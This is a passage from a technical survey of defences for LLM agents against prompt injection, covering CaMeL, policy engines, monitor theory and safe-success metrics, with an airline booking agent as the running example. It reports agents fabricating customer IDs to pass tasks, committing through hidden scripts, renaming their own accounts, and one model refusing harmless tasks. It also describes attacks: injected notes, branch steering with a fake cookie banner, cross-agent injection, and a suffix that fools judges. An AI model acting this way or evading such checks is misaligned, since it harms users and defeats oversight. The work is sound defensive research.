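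Even harmless-looking tools can do damage when injected text can influence their arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In the airline task, a fixed plan would stop a hostile fare note from adding a refund, but the note could still put a phishing link in the confirmation email. The airline could prevent the phishing link by building the email from a template and the booking record.

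### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines code-then-execute with a check on the contents of each call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
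2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as a client's name in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and returns the answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it), and tracks which other values it depends on.
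5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

In one example, a three-line program reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. If an attacker has posted a false address in the channel, the quarantined model may return it. The program would still make the same calls, but the message would go to the wrong person. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block this message. It would also block the message when the address is genuine, because a label shows only where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to supply the address, or the program would have to look it up in a trusted directory.

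The tracking also has a gap, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the second assignment never runs, and CaMeL leaves the variable labelled as trusted even though its value depends on the email. A policy could then accept a value that an attacker helped choose.

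Since the whole program exists before any tool runs, other software can check it in advance. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every path for violations of rules about the order of steps, such as the airline's ban on charging before the identity check. If it finds a violation, it gives the offending path to the planner, which can repair the program. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can easily express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can handle such rules, but not how often real plans break them.

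### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software, with a set of prompt injections to plant in the tool results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which an orchestrating agent delegates to between two and four specialized agents. Delegation alone made little difference. Without CaMeL, the five models they tested completed about 68% of the tasks on average in both versions. Giving every agent CaMeL had a much larger effect.

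| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

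Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of only three tasks. Stronger models seem to lose less under CaMeL, but the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because they were measured on 97 tasks or fewer.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had committed to a program before it saw any data. Some needed an extra action that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result. The planner also has to know the format of each result in advance, because it writes the code that reads the result before the result exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable completion rates. A CaMeL program may therefore be as fragile as a fixed script when the airline adds a column to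 its fare table.

The few attacks that succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In one case, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator pasted a website's text into its instructions to the agent that handled Slack, the chat service. That agent's planner treated the pasted text as part of the request and sent a malicious link to a third person. The researchers' fix, Multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. It stopped every attack in the benchmark, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

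All these runs had CaMeL's security policies switched off, so they measure only how much committing to a program early reduces task completion. Policies reduce it further. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched on, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original AgentDojo with no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Another 17 were harmless tasks that both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a defence that keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers made this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code, so the size of the gap may be unreliable, but its direction agrees with the other results.

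### Branches as a partial remedy

A planner can recover some flexibility by writing more branches. AgentDojo tasks need few, and CaMeL's programs for them average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to agents that operate a desktop computer, where the planner can't know which windows or pop-ups will be open. Each program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen, tests a prediction such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

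This design solved 35 of 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, within three attempts, while CaMeL without the extra structure solved 11. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. It solved 31 of 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate is more relevant for an agent that books flights, because an operator can't make five bookings and keep the best one.

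Branches also give attackers a new target. Untrusted data can't add a branch, but it can determine which existing branch runs, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They built an advertisement that imitated a cookie banner. The agent's routine for handling cookie banners clicked on it, which took the agent to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of this attack.

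Fides, another system, lets its planner choose one action at a time without reading hostile text, because the harness hides the contents of tool results from it. On the same 60 tasks, Fides solved 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent, and CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. On this evidence, calling the planner more often uses far more tokens and brings little benefit when the planner can't read the tool results.

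### When the chosen flight sells out

Suppose an airline passenger has chosen the 18:10 flight, but the last seat sells while the agent is checking her identity, so the booking call returns "sold out". A 19:40 flight still has seats for 40 dollars more. The list of alternatives includes notes from partner companies, and one note contains hostile text. Any agent should ask the passenger before booking the 19:40 flight, because she agreed to a different one.

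A written workflow searches again and offers the passenger what it finds if its engineers foresaw the problem. If they didn't, but the workflow checks that the booking succeeded, it stops and passes the case to staff while she still has her old seat. Without that check, it charges her and cancels the old seat, which breaks the invariant protecting it. The hostile note can't change the order of the steps in any of these cases.

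The fixed plan is to check identity, book the 18:10, charge the difference, cancel the old seat, and send the email. It has no step for choosing another flight, so the best outcome is a clean stop when the booking fails. The harness has to enforce that stop because the model makes no further decisions. The agent never searches again, so it never reads the hostile note.

A branching plan finds the 19:40 flight if the planner included a branch for a full flight. The program searches again, a quarantined model picks the closest alternative within the $300 limit, and the agent asks the passenger. The note could still influence which flight the quarantined model picks. If the program relied on free text instead of a status code from the booking system to learn that a flight was full, an attacker could also trigger the branch when seats were available.

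Replanning handles more surprises, such as the 19:40 selling out as well. It is fairly safe if the planner receives only a code from a fixed list. If the planner receives the full search results, it also reads the hostile note, and the new plan may follow the note's instructions.

The step-by-step agent probably does best on an ordinary day. It reads "sold out", searches, and offers the 19:40, although nobody prepared for the problem. But it also reads the note while every tool is still available. If the note contains an instruction to put the passenger's passport number in the comments field to hold the seat, the agent might follow it. The agent could also go wrong without an attacker, for example by cancelling the old seat first because that seems to free up money for the new fare.

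### Choosing an arrangement

A designer can judge how predictable a task is by asking whether the tool calls could be listed from the request alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is usually possible for an email and calendar assistant, whose sequence of actions should very rarely depend on an email's contents. It is harder for an agent that answers questions from a database, because the agent may need to see the first result before deciding whether to run another query, and a fixed plan prevents that. If the calls are the same every time, engineers may as well write the workflow themselves.

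An early plan adds more protection when the agent reads more untrusted text. A step-by-step loop is less risky for an agent that reads only records its operator controls than for one that reads websites or incoming mail. Designers should judge whether text is untrusted by who can write it, not by where it is stored. A calendar belongs to the user, but anyone who can send an invitation can put text in it.

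The more harm a wrong action would do, the more completed tasks it is worth giving up to prevent it. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate by 35.6 percentage points and the task completion rate by 40.3. If one request in a hundred contained an attack, CaMeL would prevent about 36 successful attacks and lose about 4,000 completed tasks over 10,000 requests. It would then be worthwhile only if one successful attack did more harm than losing about 110 tasks. That much harm is plausible for leaked passport data but not for a misplaced calendar entry.

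The choice is harder with GPT-5.5, which resisted all 949 attacks in the benchmark without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL therefore had no measured security benefit, and it lowered task completion by 13.4 points. Any benefit would have to come from stopping attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming competition in which every frontier model tested was vulnerable to at least some attacks, so an operator with a lot to lose shouldn't treat the benchmark result as a guarantee.

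A designer can use different arrangements for different parts of a task. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a fixed plan sets the main steps and a step-by-step agent carries out each one, with access only to the tools for that step. For the airline, the identity check, booking, charge and cancellation always come in the same order, and mistakes there are expensive, so engineers can write that part as a workflow. Finding another flight is less predictable and involves a lot of outside text, but it does little harm if the agent can only search. A step-by-step agent could do it and return a flight number, which the workflow would look up in the booking system and show to the passenger. The agent should not return a written recommendation for another model to act on, because the hostile note could be passed on inside it, as the website's text was in the Slack attack.

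## Limits on actions that a program can enforce

A fixed plan sets the order of an agent's actions, but a step can still have the wrong amount or recipient. Rules in the prompt can't reliably prevent such mistakes, as the DFKI robot experiments showed, because the harness will still run a forbidden call if the model proposes one. A policy engine is a program outside the model that permits or refuses each proposed action according to written rules. If it refuses a charge, the charge doesn't go through, whatever led the model to propose it.

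Such a program could enforce many of the rules that developers now write in prompts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or attach conditions to an action. About 17% concern only reasoning or style. A program could check another 38% by inspecting the contents of files, 29% by looking at a single command, file access or network connection, and 16% by keeping a record of earlier actions. However, only 26.4% of the checkable rules specified the commands and files they referred to, so few were ready to enforce. For example, a program cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests.

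*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that simple checks can enforce many of the stated requirements for single-domain agents without making the agents less useful, although some still need a model's judgement.

### The path of a proposed charge

Suppose the airline agent proposes to charge 60 dollars to a passenger's card. The harness sends the call to the policy engine, which handles it in six steps.

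1. Identity: the engine establishes which agent is calling and for which passenger. It takes both from the login session, because the model's text could name anyone.
2. Permissions: it looks up whether this agent may make charges at all.
3. Arguments: it checks the card, the currency and the amount.
4. History: it checks what has already happened in this case, such as whether the identity check succeeded.
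5. Decision: it allows the call, refuses it, replaces it with a safer one or holds it for a person.
6. Log: it records the call, the facts it relied on, the rule that applied and the outcome. Refusals belong in the log too, since repeated attempts at a forbidden charge may be the earliest sign of an attack.

None of this helps if the agent can reach the payment system some other way. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The agent that renamed its own account in the simulated software firm had an administrator's login. If it had been given an ordinary account, the chat system would presumably have blocked the rename without any policy engine.

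A scoped credential applies the same idea to passwords and keys. The airline could issue a payment key that expires after ten minutes and can charge only one card, up to a total of 300 dollars. If hostile text led the agent to misuse the key, the passenger could lose at most 300 dollars.

Isolation means running the agent's code in a separate environment, without direct access to other files or the network. It matters most for agents that write and run their own programs. Zheng and colleagues point out that a check on tool calls can miss a commit to a code repository if the command is inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The tool call being checked contains only a request to run the script.

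The designer also has to choose defaults for when the engine crashes or returns an error, and for when no rule matches the action. In the first case, the harness described in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks the action, so an outage of the engine also stops the agent. In the second, the policy that *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses to test its policy engine allows the action. That is understandable for a coding agent, which may have good reason to run thousands of different commands. The airline agent has only nine authorized actions, so its engine can refuse everything else.

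### A rule for charging the card

The airline wants the agent to charge a card only after it has verified the passenger's identity, the passenger has confirmed a summary, and the amount matches the quote. Here a quote is a record from the booking system that contains a flight and its fare difference. In an invented notation, the rule is:

```
on      charge(passenger, quote, amount)
allow   if identity_verified(passenger)
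        and confirmed(passenger, quote)
        and amount = price(quote)
        and not already_charged(quote)
else    refuse and return the condition that failed
```

All these facts must come from outside the model. The identity service sets the first. The second becomes true when the passenger presses a button below a summary that the harness builds from the quote. If she replied in free text instead, a model would have to decide whether "fine, I suppose" meant yes, and the rule would be only as reliable as that decision.

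| Step | Permitted sequence | Refused sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The identity check succeeds | The identity check succeeds |
| 2 | The booking system issues quote Q1: the 18:10 flight, $60 | The booking system issues quote Q1: the 18:10 flight, $60 |
| 3 | The passenger confirms Q1 | The passenger confirms Q1 |
| 4 | The agent books the 18:10 | The 18:10 sells out, and the booking system issues Q2: the 19:40 flight, $100 |
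| 5 | The agent proposes to charge $60 for Q1 | The agent proposes to charge $100 for Q2 |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse, because the passenger has not confirmed Q2 |

After the refusal, the agent can show the passenger a summary of Q2. Once she confirms it, the engine will allow the same charge.

The rule would still let the agent charge 60 dollars for Q1 in the refused sequence, because the passenger confirmed that quote and nobody has charged her for it. She would then have paid for a seat that no longer exists. The airline can prevent this by also requiring that the booking system has reserved the seat.

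A program can check the confirmation email's recipient, flight number and template, but no extra condition of this kind would establish whether the email is appropriate. A person or a model has to judge that, because a program can't reliably tell that a cheerful paragraph about holiday offers is wrong for a passenger who has just explained that she is flying to a funeral.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

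Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a program's actions and can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at an identifiable action and nothing afterward can repair it. "No charge before the identity check" is a safety property because an unverified charge breaks it immediately. "Every passenger who pays eventually gets a confirmation email" isn't, because a missing email might still arrive later, and halting the agent would only prevent it from being sent.

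Schneider's monitor is a security automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. For the airline, the states might be "unverified", "verified" and "confirmed", with a charge permitted only in "confirmed". Basin and colleagues (2012) add that the sequence of actions alone must determine whether a run complies. A rule that two passengers with identical bookings must get identical offers fails this condition, because checking it requires comparing two runs.

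*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a monitor that can halt the program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of its own. Suppressing and inserting actions lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it could hold back each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation email, then release both. If the agent never proposed the email, the payment would never happen.

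*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that this advantage disappears when actions are irreversible and the monitor has to decide on each one before it takes effect. Such a monitor, which Ray calls a gate, may allow, block or replace an action. It must let no violation through and leave every compliant run unchanged. A gate can't enforce the payment rule. If it allows the payment and no email follows, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the email. Holding the payment back would work poorly in any case, because an agent usually waits for the result before it emails the passenger. The simplest solution is probably for the airline's payment software to send the email itself.

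Ray proves that, given perfectly reliable facts, a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track. The memory holds a limited number of states and stored values, plus counters such as the total sent to each recipient. Names and amounts can take an unlimited number of values, but enforcing the rules as the agent runs still takes little computation.

Analysing the rules beforehand is harder. An engineer might want to know whether a rule could ever refuse anything, since a rule that never can is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. An algorithm exists for a narrower language in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. That language can still require authentication before access, cap spending per recipient, and ban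 sending anything after the user revokes permission.

The airline's limit on net charges cannot be expressed in the narrower language, because refunds lower the total and the limit differs between passengers. Ray's method therefore could not analyse the limit, although the engine could still enforce it. A fixed cap of 300 dollars on all charges, ignoring refunds, could be expressed in that language, but it would refuse some legitimate corrections, such as a second charge after the agent had refunded a wrong one.

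### When the rule depends on a judgement

Ray's example of a rule that needs judgement is a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A program can check the recipient against a list, but a model has to decide whether the text contains personal information. The model gives each email a score, and the gate blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks. Taking votes or adding scaffolding around the judge cannot lower that minimum if the information stays the same.

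Misses also accumulate. If an agent proposes H forbidden emails and the judge misses each independently with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

With a miss rate of 5% and ten such emails, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%. To keep the risk for a whole run of H steps below a target δ, Ray calibrates the judge to a miss rate of at most δ/H per step, which is 0.5% for a 5% target over ten steps.

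Real judges performed poorly at such targets. Ray tested 23 of them on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 for ordinary tasks and 35 for attacks. At a target miss rate of 5%, calibration gave every judge a threshold that blocked everything. At 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. These results probably understate what a judge could do in deployment, because 35 attacks are too few to calibrate a strict threshold and the judges received the instructions without context. In a separate test with context, a model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of identical actions, one of which came from an untrusted source, and ranked that one as riskier in 96.7% of pairs.

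Hostile text further weakens the guarantee. If an attacker can raise the miss rate at each step by at most η, the bound on the risk for a run of H steps rises from δ to δ + Hη. Ray added a 16-token suffix about administrator approval to the text the judges read, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. An increase of 20 points at each of ten steps takes the bound above 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. Attackers can't influence a rule like `amount = price(quote)` this way, as long as they can't change the quote.

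Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that two systems with the same judge can behave identically without a gate but carry different risks with one, because one agent stops after a refusal and the other tries a new violation. In 949 live runs, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of calls and lowered task completion. In a paired set of 389 runs, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on, which tests on recorded runs can't reveal.

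### Four ways to build the check

Policy engines differ mainly in where they check an action and how much history they keep. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the airline, the trigger might be a proposed charge, the condition an amount above 300 dollars, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. Mondl and colleagues use language models to write rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services. ActPlane and Tether check what the command resulting from a tool call does to the computer, rather than how the call is worded.

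| System | Where it checks | Memory of earlier actions | Test | What the check or its test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | At the tool call | None, in Sistla and colleagues' classification | Three datasets covering code, robot and driving agents | Actions inside a script that a tool runs |
| Cedar with generated rules | At the tool call | None, unless the harness supplies it | Recorded runs of a medical-records agent | Whether the agent remains useful |
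| ActPlane | In the operating system | Order of commands, and labels on data | 190 coding traces, and 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks | Harmful messages and file contents, and changes inside other services |
| Tether | In a disposable copy of the file system | Labels on files and on what the agent has read | Recorded runs from two coding benchmarks | Background processes, databases and attacks that only a reader would recognize |

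### Generating rules from written instructions

Models now do much of the work of turning a company's written policy into rules. In Mondl and colleagues' pipeline, one model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's prompt, tool descriptions and policy documents. Ordinary software then checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the source text.

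The software checks can't detect a valid rule that means the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Planning problems differ considerably from access rules, so translations into Cedar may well be more accurate. The survey also rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very uncertain.

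Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and hand-coded checks for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues' pipeline covered more than those 23. They also added rules taken from the code of Hong and colleagues' checks, so not every rule in the test came from written instructions.

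They then replayed 300 ordinary runs in which the agent had already passed the hand-coded checks. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of these runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record. The test was meant to measure coverage, and this result shows that coverage is broad, but a hospital could hardly use an agent that can almost never update a record. The two write rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation, but the benchmark's tasks may not have given the agent anyone to ask.

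Cedar also keeps no history, so for the airline's charging rule, the harness would have to store the identity check and the confirmed quote and pass both to Cedar with each request. Mondl and colleagues list rules about the order of actions as future work. Sistla and colleagues mention Dogwood, a newer extension of Cedar that can evaluate a history of tool calls.

### Checking what a command does

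ActPlane enforces its rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access, network connection and new process. One rule blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the source code last changed, even if the agent hides the commit in a script. ActPlane also labels data. A process that reads a file of passwords gets a label, the label spreads to whatever the process writes, and a rule can bar anything with that label from the network. An agent can add rules for itself and its subagents at runtime, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

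To test the value of this position, Zheng and colleagues generated 190 traces of coding work from 38 project rules. The agent broke a rule in 114 of them, whether directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. The agent eventually complied in 86 of these cases with ActPlane, compared with 38 to 44 for three methods that check tool calls. Those methods caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, nearly always because a model had written the rule too broadly. The agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations when it received the reason for the refusal, but after 31.4% when it received only a generic error.

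The larger test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from OpenAgentSafety, including some that involve leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. GPT-5.5 read each task description and wrote the rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of them, or 74%. It also fired on 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

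The 74% figure probably overstates the protection against attacks that arrive during a task. OpenAgentSafety's tasks can't be completed without a harmful side effect, so GPT-5.5 could often find the danger in the task description. It would have had no such warning about an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent opened later. Some of the 28 misses involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file through a service whose internal operations ActPlane couldn't observe.

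Tether postpones the effects of a command until it has checked them. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the real file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. It translates these records into 11 types of action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

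In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report now has the inventory's "sensitive" label. A check that kept no record of earlier actions would have to treat the two identical commands the same way.

This delay gives Tether a little of the power of edit automata, because it can undo file changes that nobody else has seen. It can't do the same for network traffic. A command often needs a reply before it can continue, so Tether has to release or drop each request based on what has happened so far. A card payment would present the same problem.

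Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of their test policy with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One is that an agent that starts without data labelled "secret" never receives any. The proofs apply to the 11 action types and assume that Tether has translated the command correctly. The team looked for translation errors with generated scripts and an attacking agent. The attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps.

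On recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as its judge, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy, Auto Mode blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the attacks.

The perfect score depends heavily on which runs it covers. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database operations that Tether couldn't trace, although a stricter policy can block many of these outright. Another 22% to 28% of the runs in the two benchmarks required someone to judge content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. They also refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so its error rates are likely to be higher on unfamiliar work.

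### Rules that developers switch off

Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that over-narrow rules can make an agent so much less useful that developers disable the protection. They give no figures, but this is easy to believe if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack. At its measured rates, Tether would block 10 attacks and about 470 harmless runs in every 10,000 runs, or about 47 false alarms for each real attack. A developer who reviewed these refusals might reasonably conclude that the tool was broken.

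Designers can reduce this temptation by blocking actions only for the rules that need it. When a model translated 607 project rules into ActPlane's language, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent, 29% blocked the action, and 5% ended the process. The airline's charging rule has to block the action, since even one unverified charge is unacceptable. A rule that confirmation emails should stay under 200 words can just notify the agent.

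## What happens to the task when an action is blocked

When a policy engine blocks an action, the agent is still in the middle of a task. It might find a permitted way to continue, repeat the same call until it runs out of turns, or look for a way around the rule. The number of tasks left unfinished because of a rule depends on which of these the agent does, so it can't be inferred from the number of blocked actions.

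### Safe and unsafe success

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. Let Sᵢ be 1 if it reaches the goal of task i and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation. Then

success rate: SR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ

safe success rate: SSR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate: USR = (1/N) Σ SᵢVᵢ

so that SR = SSR + USR. Researchers use other names for the safe success rate, such as "Success under Policy" in *SafePred* (2026) and "Completion under Policy" in *SkillHarness* (2026).

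A high success rate can hide unsafe behavior. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of runtime risks for workspace agents, the agents completed 93.73% of their tasks, but 70.65% of the completed runs were unsafe. The violation rate can also be misleading. *SafeStage* (2026), a robotics benchmark, warns that a robot may rarely break a rule because it rarely acts, or because it fails before reaching the dangerous part of the task.

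A fourth measure, the recovery rate, is the share of blocked runs that the agent still completes. Some researchers count only safe completions as recoveries and others count all completions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

### The price of a block in 100 tasks

In a hypothetical example, an agent without a policy engine completes 40 of 100 tasks, 25 of them with a violation. Its success rate is 40%, but its safe success rate is only 15%. The operator then adds an engine that blocks every violation. If the agent recovers and finishes safely in 20% of those 25 runs, it has 15 + 5 = 20 safe successes. If it recovers in 80% of them, it has 15 + 20 = 35. The engine prevents all violations in both cases, but the number of completed tasks falls from 40 to 20 in the first case and only to 35 in the second.

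The 60 failed runs matter too, because a violation may be the reason that a run failed. For example, the agent may have cancelled a booking that should have stayed in place. Let u be the number of successful runs with a violation and r the share of them that recover. Let v be the number of failed runs with a violation, and q the share of them that a block turns into safe successes. Blocking then changes the number of completed tasks by

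qv − (1 − r)u

Suppose 30 of the 60 failed runs contain a violation. With 20% recovery, the agent loses 20 of its 25 unsafe successes, so blocking increases total completions only if q is above two thirds. With 80% recovery, it loses five, so q only has to be above one sixth. The formula leaves out mistaken blocks, which could also cause some of the 15 safe successes to fail.

### The Verifier Tax

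*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success and recovery on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database, and it succeeds if the final database matches the expected one. The team ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each for every combination of two small open models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three architectures, 2,970 runs in total.

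- Tool-Calling: the model proposes a call and the harness runs it immediately.
- Triad: the same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor proposes a call, and a verifier approves it or rejects it with a reason.
- Triad-Safety: this works like Triad, but the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

After a rejection, the actor could revise its proposal. It had three attempts per turn, after which the harness accepted the last proposal even if the verifier had rejected it.

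| Model and domain | Tool-Calling: SR / SSR | Triad: SR / SSR | Triad-Safety: SR / SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but that safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Recovery ranged from 21% in airline tasks to near zero in retail. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without one.

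The table shows little sign that checking made the agents less successful, although the paper's title suggests it did. Safe success was already between zero and 2.6% without a verifier, and overall success never changed by more than 3.4 points. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the verifier seems to have raised safe success, but only from about one run in 150 to seven or eight. The measured overhead is therefore mostly extra tokens, some of them used by the planner, which runs every turn but does no checking.

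### What the verifier let through

A separate audit checked for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, completing an irreversible transaction without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up information such as a false customer ID. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up information in 93.7% of its retail runs.

In one Tool-Calling run, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a customer called "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool gave it access to an account. The agent completed the task and received full marks. A verifier would probably not have helped, because its prompt instructed it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's ID. If the verifier and the audit checked for different things, that would explain how the verifier could intercept 94% of violations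 while almost no run was safe.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues interpret the result as agents inventing identifiers because the legitimate path was blocked. But the Tool-Calling agents had no verifier to block them, and GPT-OSS-20B's safe success was also zero in that setup. They rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from a single unreplicated study of one benchmark. A more direct remedy would be an ordinary program that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose such a check but did not test it.

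The recovery figures also need care because Sah and colleagues count any completed task as a recovery, even if the run contains a violation. The "near zero" figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on three rejections, and a broader measure in the same paper gives retail recovery rates of 6% to 17%. Comparing runs with and without rejections is more informative. Across the 1,980 runs with a verifier, the agents completed 21.3% of those with no rejection or tool error, 18.7% of those with rejections only, 13.1% of those with tool errors only, and 7.7% of those with both. A rejection therefore made fairly little difference to agents that usually failed even without one.

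This comparison also gives little support to a mechanism that Dantas and colleagues suggest as an untested hypothesis. They reason that a model has seen few refusals in training, so a block puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, which lead to further unfamiliar situations. In the theory of imitation learning, the number of mistakes over T steps can then be proportional to T²ε instead of Tε, where ε is the model's error rate per step.

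Accepting the last proposal after three rejections hardly affected the results. It happened in only 28 runs, and treating those runs as failures removed just one success. In a real shop, though, it would let through any agent that persisted through three rejections. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) is safer because the call stays blocked when the retries run out, and the harness alerts a person.

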